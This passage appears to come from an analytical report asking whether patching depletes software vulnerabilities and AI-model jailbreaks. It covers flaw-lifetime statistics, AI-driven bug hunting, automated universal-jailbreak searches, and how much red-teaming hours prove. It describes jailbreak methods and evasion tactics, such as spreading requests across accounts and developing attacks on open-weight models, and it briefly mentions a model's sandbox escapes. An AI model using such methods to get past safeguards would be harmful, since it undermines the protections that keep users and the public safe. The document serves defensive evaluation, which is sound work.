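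In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 263 flaws from 22 years of OpenBSD and 1,630 from nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both became more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Firefox had nearly ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD, although its developers fixed them sooner on average. A short average lifetime therefore does not prove that few flaws remain.

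### The quiet months after a release

Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found a different pattern for vulnerabilities. For 700 releases of 38 popular programs, it compared the wait between release and the first public exploitable flaw with the wait between the first flaw and the second. The first wait would be longer about half the time if the rate of discovery were steady, and less than half the time if finding flaws used them up. It was longer in 62% of releases, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second across all releases was 1.54. The median first wait was 110 days.

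Clark and colleagues attributed this quiet period mainly to attackers' need to learn a new system. They found that 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, so these were hardly flaws that any newcomer would notice. They also acknowledged that one discovery may attract other searchers or show them what to look for. Under either explanation, discoveries speed up for a while even as fewer flaws remain, so a few quiet months after a release are poor evidence that a product is secure.

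AI companies may replace a model before such a quiet period ends. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after about three months, less than the median quiet period in software. But people who attack models seem to learn faster, since UK AISI had its first jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. They can reuse techniques from earlier models, much as software attackers can reuse their knowledge of old code. In about a fifth of Clark and colleagues' cases, the first flaw was already public before the new version came out. Similarly, 0DIN had stored jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 the day it came out. A developer can look for such failures by testing old attacks before launch.

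### Fixes that remove too little

The growth model assumes that one fix removes one flaw. Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days, examined the 18 that attackers were known to have used between January and mid-June 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that software makers had already patched. Some of the earlier patches had blocked the reported exploit's route but left the underlying mistake in the code.

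A fix can also remove many flaws at once. Suppose a model has 1,000 jailbreaks and each fix stops 100 of them, with no overlap. Nine fixes would remove 90% of them. If another model has only 50 jailbreaks but each fix stops just the one reported, removing 90% takes 45 fixes. Whether jailbreaks behave as sparse or dense therefore depends as much on how many each fix stops as on how many there are.

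### How far a safeguard fix reaches

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a defence built from one example of a jailbreak strategy blocks related attacks. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained a classifier on them. On average across three target models, new attacks that used the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often than before. Attacks that used altered versions of the strategies, which were not included in the retraining, succeeded 93.6% less often.

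When the team retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Filters that matched patterns in the text, another type of fix, worked well against the original strategies but deteriorated much more on the altered ones.

These results are encouraging for the defender, but Peng and colleagues wrote the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker can keep probing the repaired classifier until something works, and the team warned that attackers who knew how the fixes were made might find ways around them. The models and classifier they tested are also several generations old.

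Classifiers block far fewer attacks when the attacks are of a new kind. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing classifiers such as LlamaGuard stopped as few as 12% of attacks of kinds absent from their training. The paper's proposed system flags unfamiliar inputs and trains on them, and it blocked every test attack after a median of two updates. This shows that a developer can close a known gap quickly, but not that the updated classifier would stop the next new kind of attack.

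Some companies now make such updates routinely. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has used as its main way of updating its classifier since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training conversations, check them, retrain the classifier and test the result. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process.

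In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. That is good evidence that developers can fix jailbreaks quickly, but no evidence that the supply is running out. Before automation, Sangfor's staff could handle only three or four new threats a month, so the count depends partly on how many the company can process. Some of the threats were also new harmful subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than new ways of disguising a request.

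### The price of a fix

Stricter classifiers usually block more harmless requests, a side effect that few software patches have. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that one set of classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations with Claude, which is 19 extra refusals. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would see 38,000 extra refusals a day.

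The needless refusals that fixes cause limit how many fixes a developer can make. Suppose a company will accept one extra percentage point of needless refusals, and each fix adds 0.05 points. It can make 20 fixes before it has to stop, loosen an older one or find a better method. It could reach that limit while plenty of jailbreaks remain, even if their number is finite. The reliability-growth model leaves out this limit because it assumes fixes have no side effects.

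Better training can reduce the number of harmless requests that a retrained classifier wrongly refuses. Peng and colleagues found that retraining their classifier added very few of these refusals, although they noted that it was trained on harmless chats from the same collection as the test chats. Ming and colleagues train on harmless requests written in the same disguise as the attacks, so that the classifier does not learn to block the disguise itself. When the threat is a new subject, they use harmless questions on that subject, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. They also adjust the mix of examples according to whether the current classifier blocks too much or too little.

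The number of harmless requests a fix blocks can also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* points out that ordinary users change their behaviour as well as attackers. A classifier that blocked few harmless requests when the developer trained it may block more once people start using the model for something new.

### How a new model restarts the count

New models and features can introduce new jailbreaks, just as new code introduced new vulnerabilities in OpenBSD. The experiment by Chang and colleagues showed that retraining changes which prompts get past a model's refusals. Some old jailbreaks therefore stop working, and others may start. A separate classifier can keep its past fixes when the model is replaced, but it may miss attacks through a feature that its training examples did not cover, such as uploads of a new file type.

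A policy change can also restart part of the count by changing which prompts are jailbreaks. Prompts that got Fable 5 to search code for vulnerabilities stopped counting as jailbreaks once Fable 5.1 allowed such searches. A stricter policy would create jailbreaks without any change to the model.

If releases keep adding flaws, the number of unfixed flaws may settle at a level where fixes balance additions. If releases add *a* flaws a year and testers find each flaw at a rate of *r* a year, that level is *a*/*r*. A company that adds 10 flaws a year and finds each at a rate of 0.5 a year will settle at about 20 unfixed flaws, and its testers will keep finding about 10 a year. Without testing and fixing, the number would grow by 10 every year. The number of flaws found each year can therefore stay flat even when the fixes are useful.

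### The curve that would decide it

Individual jailbreak prompts are dense. The 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues collected allow about 9.7 million combinations of five, even before anyone varies the wording, and no developer could fix these one at a time. Techniques are far fewer, and results from Peng and colleagues suggest that retraining on one example can stop most variants of a technique. If people rarely invent new techniques, developers could deplete jailbreaks by retraining against each technique.

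UK AISI measured a 40-fold rise in the effort needed to jailbreak a newer model, but this does not show that earlier fixes had used jailbreaks up. The pace of discovery depends on both N and r, and a developer can lower r for every jailbreak at once by adding a better classifier, without having found any of them.

The best evidence against depletion comes from attackers who adapt. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, even as OpenAI was fixing the ones AISI reported. Current evidence fits Schneier's picture of an uneven stock of flaws fairly well. Developers seem able to use up well-known techniques that anyone can copy, but nobody has shown that they are using up the jailbreaks a skilled team can find with a few days' work.

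To test whether fixes use up a model's jailbreaks, a developer would need to keep the model and policy otherwise unchanged, fix each jailbreak as testers found it, and record the hours of skilled searching between discoveries. Two reports should count as one jailbreak if the same fix stops both. In the simple growth model, the number of discoveries per hour is r × (N − F), where F is the number already found and fixed. Plotted against F, this rate should fall in a straight line that reaches zero when F equals N. If testers start at 4 discoveries per 100 hours and have slowed to 3 by the time they have found 10, the estimated total is 40, with 30 still to find. A level line would mean that the fixes were making no visible difference to the rate. A line that fell steeply and then levelled off would suggest a few easy jailbreaks and many hard ones.

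Estimating such a curve requires many discoveries. If testers found 40 jailbreaks in the first 1,000 hours and 30 in the next 1,000, chance could easily explain the difference. Testers may never find that many in the best-protected models. For those, a developer could give some teams the repaired model and equally skilled teams a copy without the repairs, then compare how long each team takes to find any working jailbreak. If teams typically needed 10 hours on the unrepaired copy and 40 on the repaired model, the fixes would have removed about three-quarters of what such teams can find. If teams typically needed 10 hours on either version, the fixes would have achieved almost nothing against them, even if the company had closed many reports.

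## What cheaper searching does to old estimates

RAND's mean lifetime of 6.9 years depends not only on BUSBY's flaws but also on who was looking for flaws between 2002 and 2016 and what tools they had. If twice as many equally skilled people had been searching the same code, the hazard rate would have been roughly twice as high and the mean lifetime roughly half as long. Rediscovery rates from that period also depend on the searchers. In 2026 AI models made searching much cheaper.

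### A thousand searches for under $20,000

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release to the public. Only about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026).

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. The flaw was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but their counts could not include it because nobody had found it. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues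 point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 40, the search cost at most $500 per finding. BUSBY's developers needed two weeks to three months of skilled work to find a flaw, though they were looking for flaws worth writing an exploit for, and most of the OpenBSD findings were less serious.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library so heavily fuzzed that researchers have written papers on how to fuzz it. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the surrounding code.

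These are record ages, so they are little guide to how long a typical flaw lasts. Discoveries like these can even make lifetimes seem to grow. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured the average age of flaws when developers fixed them. If a new tool uncovers many old flaws, that average rises, even though the flaws still in the code are now likely to be fixed sooner.

### Thirty-eight thousand candidates, 629 patches

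Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The totals on 2 November 2026 were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most serious. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Reporting has sped up since May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed a total of 1,596. Patching has not kept pace. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from that month, Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by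 verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

According to the same update, Glasswing's partners together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

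VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more sceptical. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs (entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities) published in 2026 by early November. It could credit 442 of them (about 0.5%) to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of those. These low counts are weak evidence that the findings are unimportant, because most of the findings have no CVE yet and early reports to maintainers are meant to prevent attacks.

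VulnCheck has a stronger point about accuracy. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves checking to maintainers. They decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Part of the contrast with Anthropic's 94.2% comes from who judges the bugs, because that figure counts a bug as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

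Anthropic's searches can explain only part of the year's total. Epoch AI, a research group, studied CVEs from 21 large software organisations to avoid low-quality reports. It concluded that easier discovery almost certainly accounts for some of the recent increase, but that other causes may have contributed.

### Several finders in the same week

An embargo is a period in which a finder and a project's maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. It protects users only if no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the public mailing list oss-security in April and May 2026, developers debated whether embargoes still made sense. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during embargoes. Kroah-Hartman (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer,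 saw duplicate reports arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported by more than one person.

A third is well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found in older bug reports. Bagnall did not say how far apart the reports were. If the second reports came within 90 days of the first, a common deadline for disclosure, the implied hazard rate would be about 1.6 a year (−ln(2/3) divided by a quarter of a year). That is 11 times RAND's rate, and the mean lifetime would be about seven months. The comparison is loose because RAND counted only flaws that became public, and flaws that people find with AI may be easier to find than BUSBY's.

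An increase in reports would by itself also produce more duplicates. In a comment that Willison (2026) republished, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day. He said that duplicates had never happened before and now came daily. With about 20 times as many reports, there are about 400 times as many pairs that could match. More searching would therefore partly explain the daily duplicates, even if people using AI tools were no more likely than earlier searchers to look in the same places.

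ROI AI (2026), which reports flaws it finds with AI, disputed the claims about duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any a duplicate. If a third of such reports were duplicates, the chance of finding no duplicates among 12 would be under 1%, but at the older rate of 12.7% it would be about 20%. The project may not have finished checking, and duplicate rates vary widely between projects, so this is only mild evidence that Samba's rate is not universal.

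The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Reporters should still keep working demonstrations of the bug private. A message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) warns that the second person to find a bug may use it in attacks while maintainers are still keeping it secret, instead of sending them a duplicate report. Bagnall's reason for coordinating fixes anyway is that language models also make it easier to turn a published patch into an exploit.

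Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the duplicates in its records as repeats of the company's own findings. Anthropic had reported many of them to maintainers before it recognised the matches. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, which VulnCheck took as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Under Anthropic's definition, the rise is not evidence of that.

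### A hazard rate that rises

Suppose the hazard rate is in proportion to search productivity, meaning the amount of effective searching that a fixed budget buys, and that budgets stay the same. With RAND's constant hazard of h₀ = 1/6.9 a year, the share of flaws that survive two years is e^(−2/6.9), or 75%. If productivity instead doubles every six months, it grows fourfold each year, and the hazard after t years is h₀ × 4^t. Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the survival curve

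S(t) = exp(−h₀ × (4^t − 1) / ln 4).

At two years, (4² − 1)/ln 4 is 10.8, so S(2) is e^(−10.8/6.9), or about 21%. The median lifetime falls from 4.8 years to about 1.5 years.

| Time since discovery | Constant hazard | Doubling every two years | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| 1 year | 87% | 84% | 73% |
| 2 years | 75% | 66% | 21% |
| 3 years | 65% | 47% | 0.1% |

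The three columns are almost the same after six months, so a researcher with half a year of data on a few dozen flaws could not tell which one applied. An old estimate can therefore look sound for some time after it is no longer reliable.

The six-month doubling time for search productivity is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. UK AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, but task length does not translate directly into flaws found per dollar. The increase at Mozilla is closer to a measure of search productivity, but it compares two versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have spent different amounts of effort on each.

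Productivity may also rise in steps. The FFmpeg flaw survived years of fuzzing and human review until a new kind of tool found it. For flaws like this, the hazard is close to zero until a capable tool exists and high soon afterwards, so years of survival show only that the old tools could not find them. Several steps have already happened, because Anthropic has released stronger models than Mythos Preview. Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, that the latest model, Mythos 5.2, had improved again at finding vulnerabilities.

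### Automated searches for jailbreaks

Attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks too. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. In Franco's tests, automated attacks that adapted after each refusal did far better than fixed templates.

In a random search by Timm and colleagues, about one try in 16 produced a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and one in 56 did so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both weakly protected models. Each try began with 40 requests, so finding a first jailbreak would take an average of about 640 opening requests for Grok and 2,200 for Gemini, plus further requests to confirm it. A program can send that many without a skilled person watching. The search found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the number of requests needed for those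 models is unknown.

Success is often harder to detect automatically in a jailbreak search than in a software search. When a program misuses memory, a standard tool detects the error reliably. Carlini and colleagues wrote that all 112 bugs they had found with an earlier model and sent to Firefox were real. An automated jailbreak search requires judging whether an answer would help somebody do harm, and automated graders, like the one Timm and colleagues used, miss many real successes. These misses waste an attacker's money, but they can also cause a developer's own search to overlook jailbreaks that work.

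Developers can run automated searches before release and fix what they find, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, though UK AISI's testers kept finding other jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounty before Fable 5's launch did not let outside testers automate their searches through the API, so its results are much weaker evidence about long automated searches than about people working mostly by hand.

### The date and the toolset

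A robustness claim should therefore state when the testing took place and what the attackers used. If search productivity doubles every six months, a search that costs $20,000 today will cost $5,000 in a year and $1,250 in two. A claim that no attacker could break a model for less than $20,000 may be true at launch but false a year later, even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

A useful description of the toolset would include which AI models the attackers used, whether they could automate, how many requests they made and how much they spent. It should also cover their access, such as whether the developer would have suspended an ordinary user for the same behaviour. "No universal jailbreak found" would then become something like "in June 2026, an automated search using a named model found no universal jailbreak in 500,000 requests at a cost of $30,000". Another team could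 repeat that search with a newer model and publish the difference. The attacking model's name matters because a higher success rate may come partly from a newer attacking model, as in Franco's tests of Fable 5.1.

A developer might also estimate when a claim will need renewing. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. If skill at finding jailbreaks spreads at a similar pace, anyone could within months download a model as good at finding them as the one the developer used in its tests. That is a reason to repeat the tests at least twice a year, though cyber tasks are only an indirect guide to skill at jailbreaking.

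### Searching first and stopping last

Carlini and colleagues expect cheaper searching to favour defenders eventually. They compare it with fuzzing. People feared that fuzzing would help attackers, and at first it did, but it is now a routine part of securing open-source software. Developers can search a product before they release it, when attackers do not yet have it.

Suppose an unreleased model has 20 jailbreaks, and an automated search finds each one independently with probability 0.9. The developer runs the search once and fixes everything it finds. After release, an attacker who runs an identical search has a 1 − 0.91^20, or 85%, chance of finding at least one remaining jailbreak. That chance falls to about 17% if the developer runs the search twice before release, and to about 2% if it runs the search three times. When searches are cheap, a developer with more money than its attackers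 can afford the extra searches.

This advantage depends on every jailbreak being easy for the tool to find. If each search has a 1% chance of finding a particular jailbreak, that jailbreak has a 97% chance of surviving three searches by the developer. If attackers then run 100 searches in total, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it. The developer has to stop testing at some point to release the model, but attackers can keep searching for as long as it is available, and each needs only one success. They can also wait for a better tool, which the developer could not have used before launch.

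A head start helps defenders only if they have time to make repairs. Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so with a gap of four to seven months, comparable open-weight models would be available to anyone between August and November. By early November, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Greg Dahlman, a developer quoted in iTnews's *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, argued that AI had reduced the effort of finding and reporting flaws much more than the effort of patching them, and that shorter embargoes would not solve this. Money may help somewhat, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

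The developer of a hosted model is in a better position than those maintainers. It can retrain a classifier in about a day, if Sangfor's experience is typical, and the change protects every user at once. It can also keep searching after release, using each new attacking model as it appears. An attacker can search a copy of OpenBSD privately, but searching a hosted model means sending the developer hundreds or thousands of suspicious requests, and the developer may close the account. Attackers can reduce that risk by spreading requests over many accounts or by developing the attack on an open-weight model, though attacks developed on one model often fail on another.

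## What hours of red-teaming can show

A developer that reports 1,000 hours of testing and no universal jailbreak has told readers how much effort the testers made and what they found. To predict how the released model will fare, readers also need to know how likely the testers were to find a jailbreak if one existed, and how their hours compare with the hours attackers will later spend on the model.

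### The public record

UK AISI's times of 10 minutes and more than seven hours were both for biological misuse, on two models released six months apart. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* described the new model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for them in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks with many exchanges.

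Anthropic has organised longer tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. In a private bounty in 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on a later version in a week-long public challenge. Four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours on a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

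According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and then worked to block them.

| System | Date | Testers and access | What counted as a break | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model A | 2024–25 | UK AISI | Universal, biology | 10 minutes | Broken with a public attack |
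| Unnamed model B | Six months after A | UK AISI | Universal, biology | Over 7 hours | Broken with a new attack |
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype | 2024 | 183 people in a private bounty | Universal, ten questions | Over 3,000 hours | None found |
| Constitutional Classifiers, later version | February 2025 | 339 people in a public challenge | Universal, eight questions | About 3,700 hours | One found |
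| Constitutional Classifiers++ | January 2026 | Red-teamers | Universal, eight questions | About 1,700 hours | None found |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | UK AISI | Universal, cyber | 6 hours | Broken |
| GPT-5.6 | Up to July 2026 | UK AISI, with inside information | Universal, cyber | Often within hours | Broken in every round |
| GPT-5.6 | June–July 2026 | Four firms, with inside information | Harmful output on several examples | Over a month | Findings fixed before launch |
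| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Public bounty, no automation through the API | Universal, cyber | About 1,000 hours | None found |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Four firms, with feedback on blocks | Forbidden help, abilities intact | No hours given | None found |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI, with inside information | Help with writing exploits | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | Several found |
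| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | One specialist firm | Universal | About 74 hours | None found |

One UK AISI team took six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. On Anthropic's prototype, 183 people spent a combined 3,000 hours without succeeding, so that figure is only a minimum for the work a break would have taken, much as RAND could give only minimum lifetimes for the flaws that survived. Companies also choose which of their tests to publish, so the table may leave out some that went badly.

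### What zero findings prove

Suppose attackers of a given kind find universal jailbreaks in a system at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that N hours of attack produce none is

e^(−λN).

A search of N hours has about a 5% chance of finding nothing if the true rate λ is 3/N, and a smaller chance if the rate is higher. When a search finds nothing, statisticians therefore treat 3/N as a 95% upper bound on the rate.

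| Hours without a break | Upper bound on the rate | Breaks at that rate in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1 per 25 hours | About 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 per 333 hours | 300 |
| 1,700 | 1 per 567 hours | About 180 |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 100 |

Ten thousand people who each attack a model for ten hours will put in 100,000 hours in total. The figures in the last column are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. Many of the breaks would also repeat the same few jailbreaks.

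But once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it, so a developer cares a good deal about whether there will be a first one. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that 100,000 hours of attack have at most a 5% chance of producing any break. Its testers would need to spend about 5.8 million hours without finding one, or a year's work for 2,900 people.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, described this limit for software on which lives depend. The standard for the most critical systems in airliners was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no firm view of the failure rate and then sees N hours without a failure. Under simple assumptions, the chance of another T hours without a failure is

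N / (N + T).

Software that has run for a year without a failure has only an even chance of running for another year without one. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take more than 100,000 years of running the software. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a sound development process or a good record on similar products could supply that much missing evidence.

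No one claims that a chatbot's safeguards fail only once in a billion hours, but the formula supports little confidence even at much lower standards. After 3,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 45% chance of lasting another 3,700 hours and a 3% chance of lasting another 100,000. If an observer has other grounds for confidence, such as a well-understood design, and they are worth as much as 10,000 more hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another 100,000 hours rises only to about 12%.

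### The public challenge as a check

These formulas can be compared with the result of Anthropic's public challenge. The private bounty had produced no breaks in 3,000 hours, which gave an upper bound of one break per 1,000 hours, or 3.7 breaks in the challenge's 3,700 hours. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gave a 55% chance of at least one. The challenge produced one universal jailbreak, which was well within the range consistent with the bounty's results. Those results had not shown that the system was close to unbreakable.

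Anthropic changed the prototype between the private bounty and the challenge because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Those changes may have led to the break, but the results are not enough to tell. If both versions had the same underlying rate of one break per 3,700 hours, the private bounty would still have had a 44% chance of finding nothing.

A single break also leaves the rate very uncertain. For one break in 3,700 hours, the 95% confidence interval runs from one break per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

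The same problem affects the successor. If it was as easy to break as the version in the public challenge, at one break per 3,700 hours, its 1,700 hours of testing had a 63% chance of producing no universal jailbreak. Anthropic would have needed about 11,000 hours without one to show at the 95% level that the successor was harder to break. It may well have been harder, given what the designers had learned in between, but the red-teaming hours add little evidence of that.

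### Whose hours they were

These calculations count every hour of searching equally, whoever does it. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a break, but 2,900 of those hours come from people with no realistic chance of success and only 100 from specialists. For attackers as good as the specialists, this result rules out only rates above one break per 33 hours. A developer could make it much clearer what it had tested by publishing the hours of its most skilled testers separately.

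The way hours are divided among people also matters, because each person's progress builds on their earlier work. Participants in the private bounty averaged about 16 hours each, and those in the public challenge about 11. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes three successive steps, each taking one person 20 hours on average, with the wide variation that a constant hazard implies. Someone who works for 16 hours has a 5% chance of finishing all three. If ten people each work 16 hours separately, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them finishes. One person who works all 160 hours has a 99% chance. Testing by many people who each spend a short time may therefore be a poor substitute for testing by a few persistent attackers.

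People who attack models professionally also use what they learned from earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that its outside testers build up their knowledge and techniques over many launches. This makes an hour of their work more valuable than an hour of a newcomer's. Criminals who specialise in jailbreaks can gain experience in the same way.

Hours of computing are even harder to interpret than hours of human work. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For Astra it reported about 200,000. The smaller figure doesn't mean Astra was tested less, because it covers only one part of the search and counts only the computing Astra used to answer, not what the attacking models used. OpenAI also noted that its newer attacking models achieve more with the same amount of computing.

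The amount of compute given to automated attackers can affect what a test finds. UK AISI showed that AI agents appear more capable when evaluators let them use more compute. If the same holds for agents that search for jailbreaks, a test with little compute will make safeguards look stronger than they are against an attacker who can afford more.

### Shared habits and inside information

Testers who use the same methods tend to find the same jailbreaks, so their combined hours overstate how thorough the search was. The tests of Astra may be an example of this problem. Four experienced firms found no qualifying jailbreak. OpenAI retested old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark, but its search for new techniques succeeded.

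Some of the difference may have other causes. OpenAI could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while it said the firms received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. The firms also had to show that a jailbreak left the model's abilities intact. OpenAI did not say whether all the jailbreaks it found met that standard, or whether the firms tested the system before or after it had blocked those jailbreaks. Still, a reader who saw only the firms' result would not have learned about jailbreaks that OpenAI knew of.

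Testers can get more done in an hour than ordinary attackers because they have inside information. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the monitors that judge each conversation. It also switched off some defences so the institute could attack the others one at a time. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could see the exact wording of the policy and how the classifiers had labelled each message. An outsider has to guess most of this and risks being suspended or banned while trying, because OpenAI reviews suspicious accounts.

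An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably take longer than UK AISI did. Nobody knows whether six hours with inside information correspond to ten hours without it or to several hundred. A developer could find out by giving the same model to two equally skilled groups of testers, one with inside information and one with an ordinary account that the developer can ban, and comparing how long they take.

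Outsiders also have advantages. Unlike participants in Fable 5's public bounty, they can automate attacks through the API, and they can spend months on them. Differences in access can therefore bias results in either direction, and a correction that suits UK AISI's tests may be wrong for a bounty.

### When the model changes during the test

A developer that fixes jailbreaks as testers report them releases a system that the testers have spent little time on. Suppose testers work for 3,000 hours and the developer makes its last change to the classifier with 100 hours left. The testers then have only 100 hours with the released version. If they find no breaks in that time, the upper bound is one break per 33 hours, rather than the one per 1,000 that 3,000 hours without a break would give. The earlier hours are still some evidence if the change only made the classifier stricter, since attacks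 that had already failed would probably fail again. They are weaker evidence if the developer also loosened something to reduce needless refusals.

OpenAI changed its safeguards during or after both of UK AISI's cyber tests in 2026. It updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also made fixes to GPT-5.6 between rounds of testing. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every round, but this is strong evidence only about the versions it attacked. The evidence about the launch version is indirect, though it would be surprising if the last fix had ended a long run of successes.

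A model's name also doesn't reliably identify the version tested. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the versions by month, because the July versions remained in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A reported time to jailbreak "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either version.

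New models come out so quickly that testers have little time to accumulate hours on any one of them. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If 1,000 people had each attacked Fable 5.1 for an hour a week until Fable 5.2 came out, they would have spent fewer than 11,000 hours on it. The public record contains nothing close to that many hours for any version of Fable.

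### What counts as a break

The same testing can yield fewer recorded breaks if a developer defines a break more strictly. With the safeguards on, GPT-5.6 at first solved 10.0% of benchmark tasks using OpenAI's best automatically discovered jailbreak. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak itself had barely weakened the model. The 10.0% result would count as a break under a definition that includes any success on long tasks, but not under one that requires performance close to that of an unprotected model.

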